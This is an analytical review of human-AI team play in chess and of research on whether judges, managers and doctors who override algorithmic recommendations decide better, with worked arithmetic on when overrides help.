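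The 21 participants came from a local chess club, and their online blitz ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. Maia always played at 1500. The participants knew that their partner was an AI, but not which one or how strong. After some practice positions, each played one full game against a program with a rating close to their own. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a score of 0.71. The same people did not also play alone for comparison, so it is unclear from this score whether Maia helped.

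Over 1,167 moves, participants were the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They switched on 405 moves, or about one in three.

Several participants chose to be the hand when they faced too many options, so that Maia would narrow the choice for them. Others chose to be the brain when a valuable piece was in danger. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", after an early Maia move had lost a knight. Some took a role on an obvious move to see whether Maia would get it right. One participant became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose, though it makes mistakes because it imitates people.

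Before the game, 14 of the 21 said they would rather be the hand with a stronger partner, and 13 said they would rather be the brain with a weaker or equal one. Most, then, preferred to let the better player name the piece, as in the 2024 experiments.

#### Predicting a switch

The researchers tracked participants' eyes through a webcam. Their gaze was spread more widely over the board before they switched roles than before they stayed in one, with an average vertical spread of 633 pixels compared with 563. Surprise, which software estimated from their faces, made no detectable difference.

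Among 21 players, a measure of how critical the position was did not differ significantly between turns when people switched and when they stayed, although the researchers had expected more switching in critical positions. Yang's earlier account, *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, covers eight players and reports that they switched more in complex positions.

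Nargund and colleagues then trained a program to predict switches by players it hadn't seen. They scored it by average precision, the share of its predicted switches that were real, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for predicting a switch. Random guessing would score 0.39.

| Information available to the program | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.56 |
| The board position only | 0.51 |
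| Gaze and timing only | 0.42 |

Most of the predictive accuracy came from the position. Gaze and timing alone predicted switching barely better than guessing, and the results varied enough between groups of players that the difference could be noise. This is somewhat at odds with the paper's emphasis on gaze. It also suggests that the position influenced switching in ways the paper's measure of criticality missed.

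Even with all the information, only about half of the switches the program predicted actually happened, and it missed 44% of those that did. A system that changed roles automatically based on these predictions would often do so when the person wanted to keep their current role. The researchers suggest using such predictions to offer a change instead.

#### Worse moves after a switch

Moves were worse on turns when people switched roles, with an average loss of 79 centipawns compared with 60 when they kept the same role. The estimated increase in loss was 29% after allowing for differences between players.

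Switching may have caused some of this. One participant described the brain role as "double thinking", because it meant choosing a piece and also guessing what Maia would do with it. Deciding between the roles adds another task. But people may also have wanted to switch in positions where they and Maia were likely to make mistakes. The criticality measure gives little evidence of this, but the board-only predictions were successful, so it remains possible.

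The extra loss also isn't purely human error, because Maia made about half of the moves after a switch. The hand makes the move, and a player who switches to brain has to switch back to hand before switching to brain again. To test whether switching does harm, an experimenter could let people request switches and grant a random half of them.

### Which role has more influence

Many participants felt that naming the piece gave them more control, but judging by the number of options, the hand seems to have more. At the start of a game, the brain can name only a pawn or a knight, and if it says "pawn", the hand still has 16 moves to choose from.

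Which partner has more influence on the outcome can change from one position to the next, and neither the feeling nor the count measures that influence. Chess.com's guide gives an example in which the brain will obviously say "queen". Two of the queen's moves are checkmate and another is stalemate, which is a draw, so the hand decides the result. If only one knight move is legal, the brain chooses the exact move by saying "knight".

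For influence over whole games, Hamade and colleagues report a result that helps. Maia playing alone scored 40% against a team with Leela as the brain and Maia as the hand. Two equal copies of Maia would score 50% against each other, which gives most of this table:

| Brain | Hand | Score against Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | Maia | 0.50 |
| Leela | Maia | 0.60 |
| Leela | Leela | Close to 1 |
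| Maia | Leela | Unknown |

The third row is a safe assumption because Leela is far stronger than Maia. Replacing a Maia brain with Leela while keeping Maia as the hand adds 0.10 to the score, or about 70 Elo points. Replacing the hand as well adds nearly 0.40 more.

The order of the replacements matters, so these scores don't show that the hand has four times as much influence as the brain. The second replacement may add so much only because Leela is already choosing the piece. The missing row, with Maia as brain and Leela as hand, would settle which role has more influence for this pair. A score above 0.60 would mean that the hand does. The score probably would be that high, because a strong hand can avoid the worst moves with almost any piece, while a weak hand can put a piece on the wrong square even when a strong brain has chosen the right one.

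For comparison, a single well-timed engine move raised the weaker side's score to about 0.7 in Keren's games. Those games used different engines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that choosing one complete move at the right moment can help more than making half of the decision on every move.

Leela also named pieces without accounting for what Maia would do with them. Teams with a compatible brain beat the Leela-led team, so the brain can have more influence than the 0.10 figure indicates.

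### Better partner models and other move rates

The partners in the 2024 experiments were programs, mostly ones that imitate people. This helped Tree and Expector, which could use a model very similar to the partner they were playing with. A real person would fit the model less well, get tired, and perhaps learn the engine's strategy. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested these engines with human partners. Shoresh and Loewenstein also combined Maia and Leela, using a manager that picks between their moves, but their teams were simulated too.

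Models that predict human moves have improved, however. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) starts with Maia-3, the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, and adds Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely. In Lichess blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 60.1% to 66.1%. It helped most where Maia-3's top prediction would have lost to a tactic and the player avoided that move.

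An engine that used Maia-3 to model a very strong partner would therefore sometimes predict blunders that the partner wouldn't make, and play too cautiously. For players rated below 2500, who are closer in strength to the partners in these experiments, Carlson's system has no engine evaluations and predicts about as well as Maia-3.

An engine could also adapt to a particular person. Carlson describes earlier work that needed at least 5,000 of a player's games, and a newer method that needs only about 20. In Carlson's system, information about a player's style added just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy for the strongest group. A partner's rating may therefore be nearly enough to predict their typical move, but perhaps not their rare, serious mistakes, which matter more to an engine deciding whether to sacrifice a knight.

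The tag-team experiments also didn't test different move rates. The coin was always fair, so they don't show what happens when one partner moves much more often than the other. The example at the start of this section suggests that the best choice could change with the odds. In that example, an engine that had learned to play the quiet move with a fair coin would still play it with a partner who moved only one time in six, and would lose 0.11 of expected score. Repeating the experiment with several odds would show how often that happens in real positions, and would not require human players.

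## Choosing between conflicting recommendations

When a team has two fast recommenders, its slow partner can skip many decisions by choosing only when the recommendations differ. Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated such a team in chess. With a chooser that had perfect foresight, the team scored twice as much as its better member. The best realistic chooser, a trained program, achieved about 36% of that gain. Shoresh and Loewenstein did not test human choosers, and older results with a human chooser come from small samples.

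### Two chess computers and one person

The mathematician Ingo Althöfer played this way two decades before the freestyle tournaments. Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"* (German for "three-brain"), describes a team of two commercial chess computers and himself. He entered each position into both machines. If they proposed the same move, he had to play it. If they differed, he had to choose one of the two.

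The team won 7 of its first 20 games against club players and lost the rest. In the one game that Althöfer printed in full, the machines agreed on 12 of 33 moves, so he had a choice on the other 21. On move 28 he chose a knight move and overlooked a queen sacrifice that soon cost him the game. The other machine's proposal would have kept the position unclear. Three moves earlier, a quiet rook move would have won outright, but neither machine proposed it. Althöfer could choose only between the machines' proposals, so he couldn't have played the winning move even if he had seen it.

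Later teams did better. Whittington (1996), in *AEGON news 2*, lists Althöfer's experiments over a decade in which his own rating stayed around 1900–1950:

| Year | Ratings of the two programs | Games | Team's estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1500 and 1500 | 20 | 1720 |
| 1987 | 1800 and 1800 | 20 | 2100 |
| 1989 | 1960 and 2090 | 8 | 2250 |
| 1992 | 2230 and 2260 | 25 | 2500 |
| 1995 | 2450 and 2390 | 8 | 2525 |

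Whittington concludes that the method added about 200–300 points to the programs' average, but warns that the samples were small. A rating estimated from eight games can easily be off by 100 points, so the 75-point gain over the better program in 1995 is compatible with no gain at all. Althöfer also decided how long the machines should think, and in 1985 gave them more time in tactically difficult positions. Some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from his choices between their recommendations. Still, the 1992 programs were about 300 points stronger than he was, so the results are at least a hint that a chooser can help recommenders stronger than the chooser.

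He later loosened the rule. In the version that Althöfer (1998) describes, each program listed several of its best moves and he could pick any move from either list. With two commercial programs, he beat the grandmaster Artur Yusupov 5–3 at chess with shuffled starting positions. Longer lists are less likely to omit the right move, but the chooser then has to decide on almost every turn, which removes the original rule's main advantage for a slow partner.

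### What agreement hides

Suppose two recommenders, A and B, face a long series of decisions with one right answer each. The chooser can pick the right answer only if at least one of them has found it. These invented figures show how much depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Score with a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
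| Equally good, unrelated mistakes | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% | 99% |
| Equally good, shared mistakes | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| A much better than B | 78% | 17% | 2% | 3% | 97% |

In the first two rows, A and B are each right 90% of the time. When they share mistakes, they disagree less often, so the person has about half as many decisions to make, but five times as many errors get through. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean that both recommenders are reliable, or that they learned from the same data and fail in the same places.

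If $b$ is the share of decisions on which both are right, $d$ the share on which exactly one is, and $c$ the chance that the chooser then picks the right one, the team is right with probability

$$b + d\,c$$

With two equally good recommenders, any chooser who does better than a coin toss improves on both. In the third row, however, A by itself is right 95% of the time, and when only one of the two is right, it is A in 17 cases out of 19. The chooser has to be right in more than 89% of these cases to improve on A, and even a perfect chooser would add only two percentage points.

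Chess programs are known to share some mistakes. Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With 'Artificial Brainstorming'* describes a position that the mathematician Roger Penrose devised in 2017, in which Black has stronger pieces in awkward places. An experienced human player could easily draw it as White, but powerful programs judged that Black had a clear advantage. If two such programs agreed on a losing move there, the only team member who understood the position would not get to choose.

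Someone could look for agreed errors by checking a sample of the agreed decisions. In the second row, the person chooses in 10 of every 100 decisions. Checking one in ten of the other 90 would nearly double that workload and catch, on average, 0.5 of the five errors.

### Maia, Leela and three managers

Shoresh and Loewenstein gave the choice to a "manager". Their recommenders were Maia, the network that imitates human players, at a strength of about 1900, and a Leela network of nearly the same strength, which had learned only by playing itself. Neither searched ahead. The game went as follows:

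1. On each of the team's turns, Maia and Leela each recommend a move.
2. If they recommend the same move, the team plays it.
3. If they differ, the manager picks one of the two. If the manager has no preference, chance decides.

The opponent was a version of Stockfish limited to a very shallow search. Each team played it 1,000 times, once with each colour from each of 500 opening positions. The researchers compared three kinds of manager.

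The **chess expert** was a stronger version of Stockfish. It evaluated both recommended moves and picked the one it rated higher.

The **trained manager** saw only the position, not the recommended moves, so it had to learn which engine to trust rather than which move was better. To train it, the researchers collected positions in which Maia and Leela disagreed and played the game out from each recommendation, with the current version of the manager making the remaining choices. They trained the next version on the results and repeated the process.

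The **all-knowing manager** could predict every reply by the opponent. For each disagreement, it played out both moves to the end of the game, with the better member making the rest of the team's moves, and then picked the move that led to the better result.

| Team | Score against Stockfish | Share of the all-knowing manager's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | |
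| Chess expert, shallowest search | 0.478 | 20% |
| Chess expert, best result at any depth | 0.501 | 25% |
| Trained manager | 0.544 | 36% |
| All-knowing manager | 0.799 | 100% |

The shares measure how much of the gap between Maia's score and 0.799 each manager closed. Choosing at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone didn't help. The trained manager's improvement over Maia equals about 100 points by the Elo formula.

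More chess knowledge hardly helped the expert as a manager. At its greatest search depth, it would have scored 0.942 against the same opponent by choosing every move itself, but the team it managed never scored above 0.501. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it suffered from a "curse of knowledge". It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, even though Maia and Leela would be playing. A conventional engine makes the same mistake when it sacrifices a knight and leaves a weak partner to find the follow-up.

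The expert-managed team did better than Maia and Leela, but far worse than its own manager would have done alone. If the manager counts as a member, the team has no synergy, and anyone who has such an expert should let it play alone. The comparison still suggests that a chooser needs to know both the recommenders and the task. It isn't a clean test of that, because the trained manager had learned from thousands of results with this pair against this opponent, and the expert had no such experience.

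### Why the potential may be out of reach

Shoresh and Loewenstein regard 0.799 as a lower bound on what a perfect manager could achieve, because their manager tried only one continuation per move. That is correct for a manager who knows exactly how the opponent will reply, but no person knows this, so 0.799 could be well above what a person could reach.

Part of that score may come from hindsight. Suppose two moves are equally good and each leads to a win 40% of the time, for reasons nobody could foresee. A chooser who has already seen how both games end will win if either game is a win, which happens $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, of the time. The all-knowing manager could gain this advantage at every disagreement, even if neither recommender were better than the other at anything. A control experiment could measure the effect by pairing Maia with a slightly randomised copy of itself. Any gain the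 all-knowing manager made with that pair would have little to do with the different strengths of human-like and machine-like play.

The trained manager chose without seeing the future, so its gain does not have this problem. The gain shows that Maia and Leela have different strengths and that a chooser can learn to recognise some of them. People might find this hard to copy. The researchers compared positions where the trained manager chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using 15 features a chess player would understand, such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. The manager tended to choose Maia later in the game and when the opponent had fewer moves available, but every difference was small. A simple weighted sum of the features produced a manager that always chose the same player. A large neural network using the same features reached 0.47, so the features contain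 useful information, but apparently not as a rule that a person could remember.

None of these experiments used a human manager, and Maia, which matches human moves a little more than half the time, stood in for the human recommender. A human manager could examine both recommendations, ask a human partner for reasons, and notice when a position was beyond a familiar engine's ability. However, a person would also tire and would see far fewer games than the training program did.

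### When one recommender is much stronger

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. They strengthened the opponent too, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5.

All the managers did worse as the gap grew. At the smallest gap, the chess expert and the trained manager both improved on Leela alone, with the expert now ahead. At the two larger gaps, neither did. The all-knowing manager still gained considerably, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The researchers infer that a weak member can contribute a few very valuable moves, but that these are hard to find among many bad ones.

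The third row of the invented table shows why. The stronger A is relative to B, the more often B is wrong when they disagree, and the surer a chooser must be to side with B. Those odds would be a reason for a human chooser to hesitate even if the valuable moves were real. Some of them may not be, because hindsight would make the all-knowing manager look good whatever the gap in strength. The manager would also choose the weaker member sparingly if only a few of that member's moves happened to turn out well.

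### A program takes over the choice

In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers*, a 2024 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen argued that the human member of a centaur usually decided which program to follow when programs gave conflicting advice, rather than contributing chess judgement. Engines then became so strong that having a person decide stopped making sense. Cowen thought the choice between engines had become interesting again because engines such as Stockfish and AlphaZero work on quite different principles, but he said that a program now made that choice.

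His evidence was a Quanta Magazine article about *Diversifying AI*, by Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023). They trained one network to play as ten players, rather than combining different engines. They rewarded nine of the players for placing their pieces differently from the teammate they most resembled, and the tenth only for winning. Each player then played the original AlphaZero from 74 openings, with about a tenth of a second per move, and they repeated every pairing 500 times.

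| Who plays | Share of points against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Best single player | 54.3% | 30 |
| Player selected for each opening | 57.2% | 50 |
| Player selected with hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

Of the 50-point advantage, 30 points came from the new training and required no selection. The best of four selection rules added about 21, roughly two-thirds of what selecting with perfect hindsight would have added. The other three rules added only about 10.

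The choice in these games also differed from the one Cowen described, because the program picked a player for a whole game and never compared conflicting moves. It based this choice on how each player had scored in the other 499 repetitions of the same opening against the same opponent. A freestyle player in 2005 had no comparable record, although Stephen's files of online engine games served a similar purpose.

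The puzzles come closer to Cowen's description. All ten players searched each position, and the program compared their evaluations. To guard against overestimates, it followed the player with the lowest evaluation among those close to the highest. With the largest search, the selected player solved about 9% more puzzles than the best single player on a set of 200 that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected. On the other four sets, the difference was between −0.6% and +1.7%. Picking a player with the correct answer whenever there was one would have solved more puzzles on every set.

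Zahavy and colleagues also tried selecting a player before any player had searched, which would have saved most of the computing, but this did no better than always using the best player. Shoresh and Loewenstein's manager succeeded using only the position, perhaps because they had trained it for that task, whereas Zahavy and colleagues' rules relied on quick estimates that the players already produced.

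### What is left for a human chooser

Althöfer expected a program to replace him as the chooser. In 1985 he called the human chooser an interim solution, because he didn't yet know what criteria to give a program. Later researchers avoided this problem by training programs on game results, but they needed a great many. Shoresh and Loewenstein trained on games from more than 28,000 opening positions. A hospital or a court can't replay a case 500 times with different advisers, so a person may remain the chooser there simply because nobody can train a replacement. The same lack of results makes it hard to find out whether the person chooses well.

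A person can also choose for reasons other than strength. Whenever his machines disagreed, Althöfer took the sharper move, and none of his first 20 games ended in a draw. If two recommendations are about equally good, such a preference changes the kind of game the team plays without weakening its play much. The person is then choosing the team's aims more than improving its moves. A program could apply the same preference, but somebody would have to decide on it first.

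Machines can still agree on a wrong answer, and so far people have been useful in finding these shared mistakes. Chess players composed many of the puzzles in Zahavy's collection specifically to fool computers. A version of AlphaZero trained with fewer resources initially solved under 4% of the Penrose-style positions. After it practised by playing itself from those positions, without being shown the solutions, it solved 96% of them and 88% of positions held back from the same collection. But practice on one of Penrose's positions carried over poorly to another, where it succeeded only 12% of the time, so somebody would have to keep looking for new kinds of position that the machines all get wrong.

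## Whether human overrides improve decisions

People who can overrule a machine usually do better than they would unaided, but often worse than the machine would alone. In one American city, about 90% of bail judges made less accurate decisions by overruling a risk algorithm, and about 10% made more accurate ones. In a Wisconsin trial, the judge did better than the algorithm. Overrides tend to help when the person is better at the task than the machine or has relevant information that it lacks.

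### Counting repairs and spoiled decisions

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A person overrides 80 of its decisions, correcting 30 errors but making 50 correct decisions wrong, so the team gets 880 right. If the person alone would have got 800 right, the team shows augmentation, because it did better than the person alone, but not synergy, because it did worse than the machine alone.

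This person is much better than chance at finding the machine's errors. Eighty overrides chosen at random would fix about 8 errors and overturn 72 correct decisions. The person's overrides still do more harm than good, because the machine makes nine correct decisions for every error, so there are many more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one.

Let $a$ be the machine's accuracy, $t$ the share of its errors that the person overrides, and $f$ the share of its correct decisions that the person overrides. If every case has two options, overriding an error always repairs it, and the team's accuracy is

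$$a + (1-a)\,t - a f$$

Overrides therefore raise accuracy when

$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

In the example, $t$ is 30% and $f$ is about 5.6%, so their ratio is 5.4. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, overrides improve decisions only if the ratio is above 9. The table shows the results for the same person, with the same $t$ and $f$, working with better or worse machines.

| Machine alone | Errors repaired | Correct decisions spoiled | Team |
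|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 60 | 44 | 816 |
| 900 | 30 | 50 | 880 |
| 950 | 15 | 53 | 912 |
| 990 | 3 | 55 | 938 |

The same person, equally skilled in each case, improves the weakest machine's decisions and worsens those of the others. This arithmetic explains the asymmetric error channel that Ciancarini and Pareschi describe. In practice, $t$ and $f$ would probably change too. People may override a machine less often once they learn how good it is, and a better machine's few errors may be harder to spot.

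Errors can also differ in cost. If repairing an error saves $C_r$ on average and spoiling a correct decision costs $C_s$, then overrides are worthwhile when the share of them that repair an error is greater than

$$\frac{C_s}{C_r + C_s}$$

If all errors are equally harmful, overrides improve decisions only when more than half of them correct a mistake. In the example only 37.5% do, so the team would do better without overrides.

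But suppose the machine decides which patients don't need a scan, and the person overrides some of those decisions by ordering one. If a missed tumour is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, only one override in eleven has to find a tumour for the person to break even. The person in the example would then be well worth having, despite lowering the number of correct decisions. If the overrides instead cancelled scans the machine had ordered, ten in eleven would have to be right to break even.

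### Outcomes that nobody observes

Organisations can rarely count directly how many overrides corrected a mistake and how many introduced one, because they don't see what would have happened under the rejected decision. If an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant before trial and the judge detains them, nobody finds out whether they would have committed a crime, whereas the outcome is visible when the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

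People also choose which cases to override. If they mostly override difficult ones, their success rate on those cases may look poor beside the machine's overall accuracy, even if the machine would have done worse on the same cases. Strictness also complicates the comparison, because a judge who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct among them even if the judge predicts misconduct no better than the algorithm.

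A randomised trial can get around part of the problem. Suppose 2,000 defendants are split at random into two equal groups, and the judge sees the algorithm's recommendations for only one group. Without recommendations, the judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 140 are arrested again. With recommendations, the judge releases 690, of whom 130 are arrested again. In each group, 560 defendants are released and not arrested again.

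The judge errs by releasing someone who offends or by holding someone who wouldn't have. Let $n$ be the unknown number of people in each group who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge then makes $140 + (n - 560)$ errors without recommendations and $130 + (n - 560)$ with them. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, $n$ is about the same in both and cancels when we subtract. The recommendations therefore prevented about 10 errors, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

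Where a trial isn't possible, researchers can sometimes use the fact that cases reach strict or lenient decision-makers more or less by chance.

### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) used that kind of chance assignment to study 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm gave each defendant points for factors such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

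To compare each judge with the algorithm, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. Judges rotated through shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place reached a strict or a lenient judge largely by chance.
2. The researchers took all defendants whose risk score was at or below some cutoff. For each judge, they compared the share released with the rate of misconduct among those released. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.
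3. They extended the pattern across judges to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released everyone below the cutoff.
4. They repeated this for many cutoffs, and compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of all defendants.

Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of the defendants below a cutoff, and the misconduct rates among those released are 14%, 15% and 15.5%. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if everyone below the cutoff were released. If a judge who released the same share of all defendants as the cutoff rule had a misconduct rate of 18%, the judge's choices would have added two percentage points to the rate.

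The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The two groups of judges had similar experience, demographics and political affiliations, but the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and in similar kinds of cases. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges or signs of mental illness. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a program to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges were more accurate than the program that imitated them, while the worse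 judges were less accurate than theirs, so the extra information was evidently making their decisions worse.

The worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predict little. They also let irrelevant cases influence their decisions. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, reports that after one of these judges heard the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The better judges showed no such drop.

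These results depend on extending the pattern to defendants whom the judges detained. When the researchers did not use the chance assignment of judges and made only the most extreme assumptions about detained defendants, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Their main estimates are far more precise and changed little when they extended the pattern in other ways. The estimates for individual judges are still generally too noisy to identify which judges belong to the better 10%.

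The comparison also assumes that judges should minimise misconduct at a given release rate, as that city's law required. A judge who accepted a slightly higher risk by releasing a parent to look after young children would count as less accurate.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with a different result. A judge decided whether to require cash bail or to release the arrestee on a signature, without a deposit. In a random half of cases the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula based on criminal history and age. In the preprint, Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the formula disagreed:

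| | Judge didn't see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge more lenient than the formula | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge harsher than the formula | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the judge's decisions.

No group in the trial had the formula deciding alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. When the formula recommended cash bail but the judge required no deposit, they could see what happened. When the formula recommended release but the judge required cash bail, they couldn't see what would have happened without it, so they considered the best and worst possible outcomes. The range stayed fairly narrow because these cases were a small share of the total.

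The formula alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was the better choice if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing somebody who then committed a crime. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model, for recommendations, and it did worse than the judge too. Current models are far more capable, so that result may not hold for them. All the trial's figures are based on interim data.

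The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared the judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, which tests whether the judges or the algorithm are better at ranking defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison used the formula's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. Some of the formula's disadvantage may therefore come from where officials set the threshold for cash bail, and a more lenient threshold could make it look better. The Wisconsin study also covers only one court, and its judge may have been one of the minority who do well.

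Other findings suggest that judges change how they use advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding a bail recommendation changed Kentucky judges' decisions even when the underlying risk prediction stayed the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed.

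Algorithms seem to have changed court decisions less than their supporters or critics might expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Man and Machine* and found that these tools had changed pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### Hiring, medicine and child welfare

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The firms began using the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, which mattered because workers spent a large part of their time with the firm in paid training.

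Managers could still hire applicants with lower test scores. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who appeared to do this more often made worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, rather than because they know more about the applicants.

This is evidence against frequent overrides, but it doesn't show that the average exception was a mistake. The researchers compared managers without randomly assigning how often each made exceptions. A manager who made only a few could have chosen them well. Length of employment also doesn't capture all of a worker's value, since a productive employee may leave sooner for a better job.

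The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe work by Abaluck and co-authors (2021) on doctors who departed from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Differences in how much patients would benefit didn't justify most of these departures. But Finkelstein and co-authors (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do. They may do this because they know when a guideline doesn't fit. If so, some departures reflect expertise, although the finding alone doesn't show that doctors' families end up healthier.

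Some evidence suggests that caseworkers' overrides in child-welfare screening improved accuracy and reduced racial disparities. Judges' overrides of risk scores, however, have sometimes disadvantaged Black defendants. Whether overrides help evidently depends on the setting, so a finding about whether people should have the final say in one institution is weak evidence about another.

The algorithms in these studies were mostly simple scores, tests or guidelines, and all of them predate current AI systems. A person could often have known something relevant that the tool didn't include. A system that can read a whole case file would miss less of this information, though it might make new kinds of error.

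### Experiments with all three baselines

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by using cases whose correct answers the researchers already know. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the courts.

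| Experiments | Team compared with its better member, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either alone.

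The final decisions were 4 percentage points less accurate than the AI's for the hotel reviews and 17 points more accurate for the bird task. People were better than the AI at the bird task, so they could have gained 8 of those 17 points by ignoring its advice. They could gain the other 9 only by accepting the advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

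Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern with generative AI. People gained more from working with it when the AI alone was better than they were and when it explained its output. The earlier analysis had found no clear benefit from explanations. Researchers didn't assign these features at random across experiments, so something else about the experiments with explanations could account for the larger gains.

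The update covers only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the models in it are probably much less capable than current ones. If AI has improved more than people have since those papers were written, the first table in this section suggests that overrides now do more harm on average in the same tasks. Confirming this would require direct comparisons with current models.

### Too much trust or too little

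Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured both in ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether someone would be arrested again. Most of the datasets come from studies published between 2019 and 2024.

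The AI was right in 77% of cases. In 21% of cases, people's own judgement differed from correct advice, and they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13%, their judgement differed from wrong advice, and they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. For 1,000 cases, this works out roughly as follows:

| | AI right, person disagrees | AI wrong, person disagrees |
|---|---|---|
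| Cases | 210 | 130 |
| Person switches to the AI's answer | 71 | 26 |
| Person keeps their own answer | 139 | 104 |

The bottom row shows the overrides, of which 104 corrected an AI error and 139 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Assuming people kept their answers whenever they already agreed with the AI, they got about 735 cases right with its advice, compared with the 690 they would have got alone and the 770 the AI got alone. These are averages across very different tasks, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI.

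Under-reliance on the AI lost the team 139 correct answers, compared with 26 for over-reliance. Telling people to trust the AI more would help only a little, because even if they always accepted its advice, the team would get 770 right, the same as the AI alone.

Almost all of the team's possible gain over the AI depends on people recognising the AI's errors. A standard signal-detection model separates this ability from a general willingness to accept advice. In the model, if people remained as poor as before at telling right advice from wrong but overrode the AI only when they felt most certain it was wrong, the team would get about 775 cases right at the best possible level of trust. If people could always recognise the AI's errors when they disagreed with it, the team would get 900 right.

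Berger and colleagues propose instead that one person and the AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice decides. In simulations with the recorded judgements, this was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

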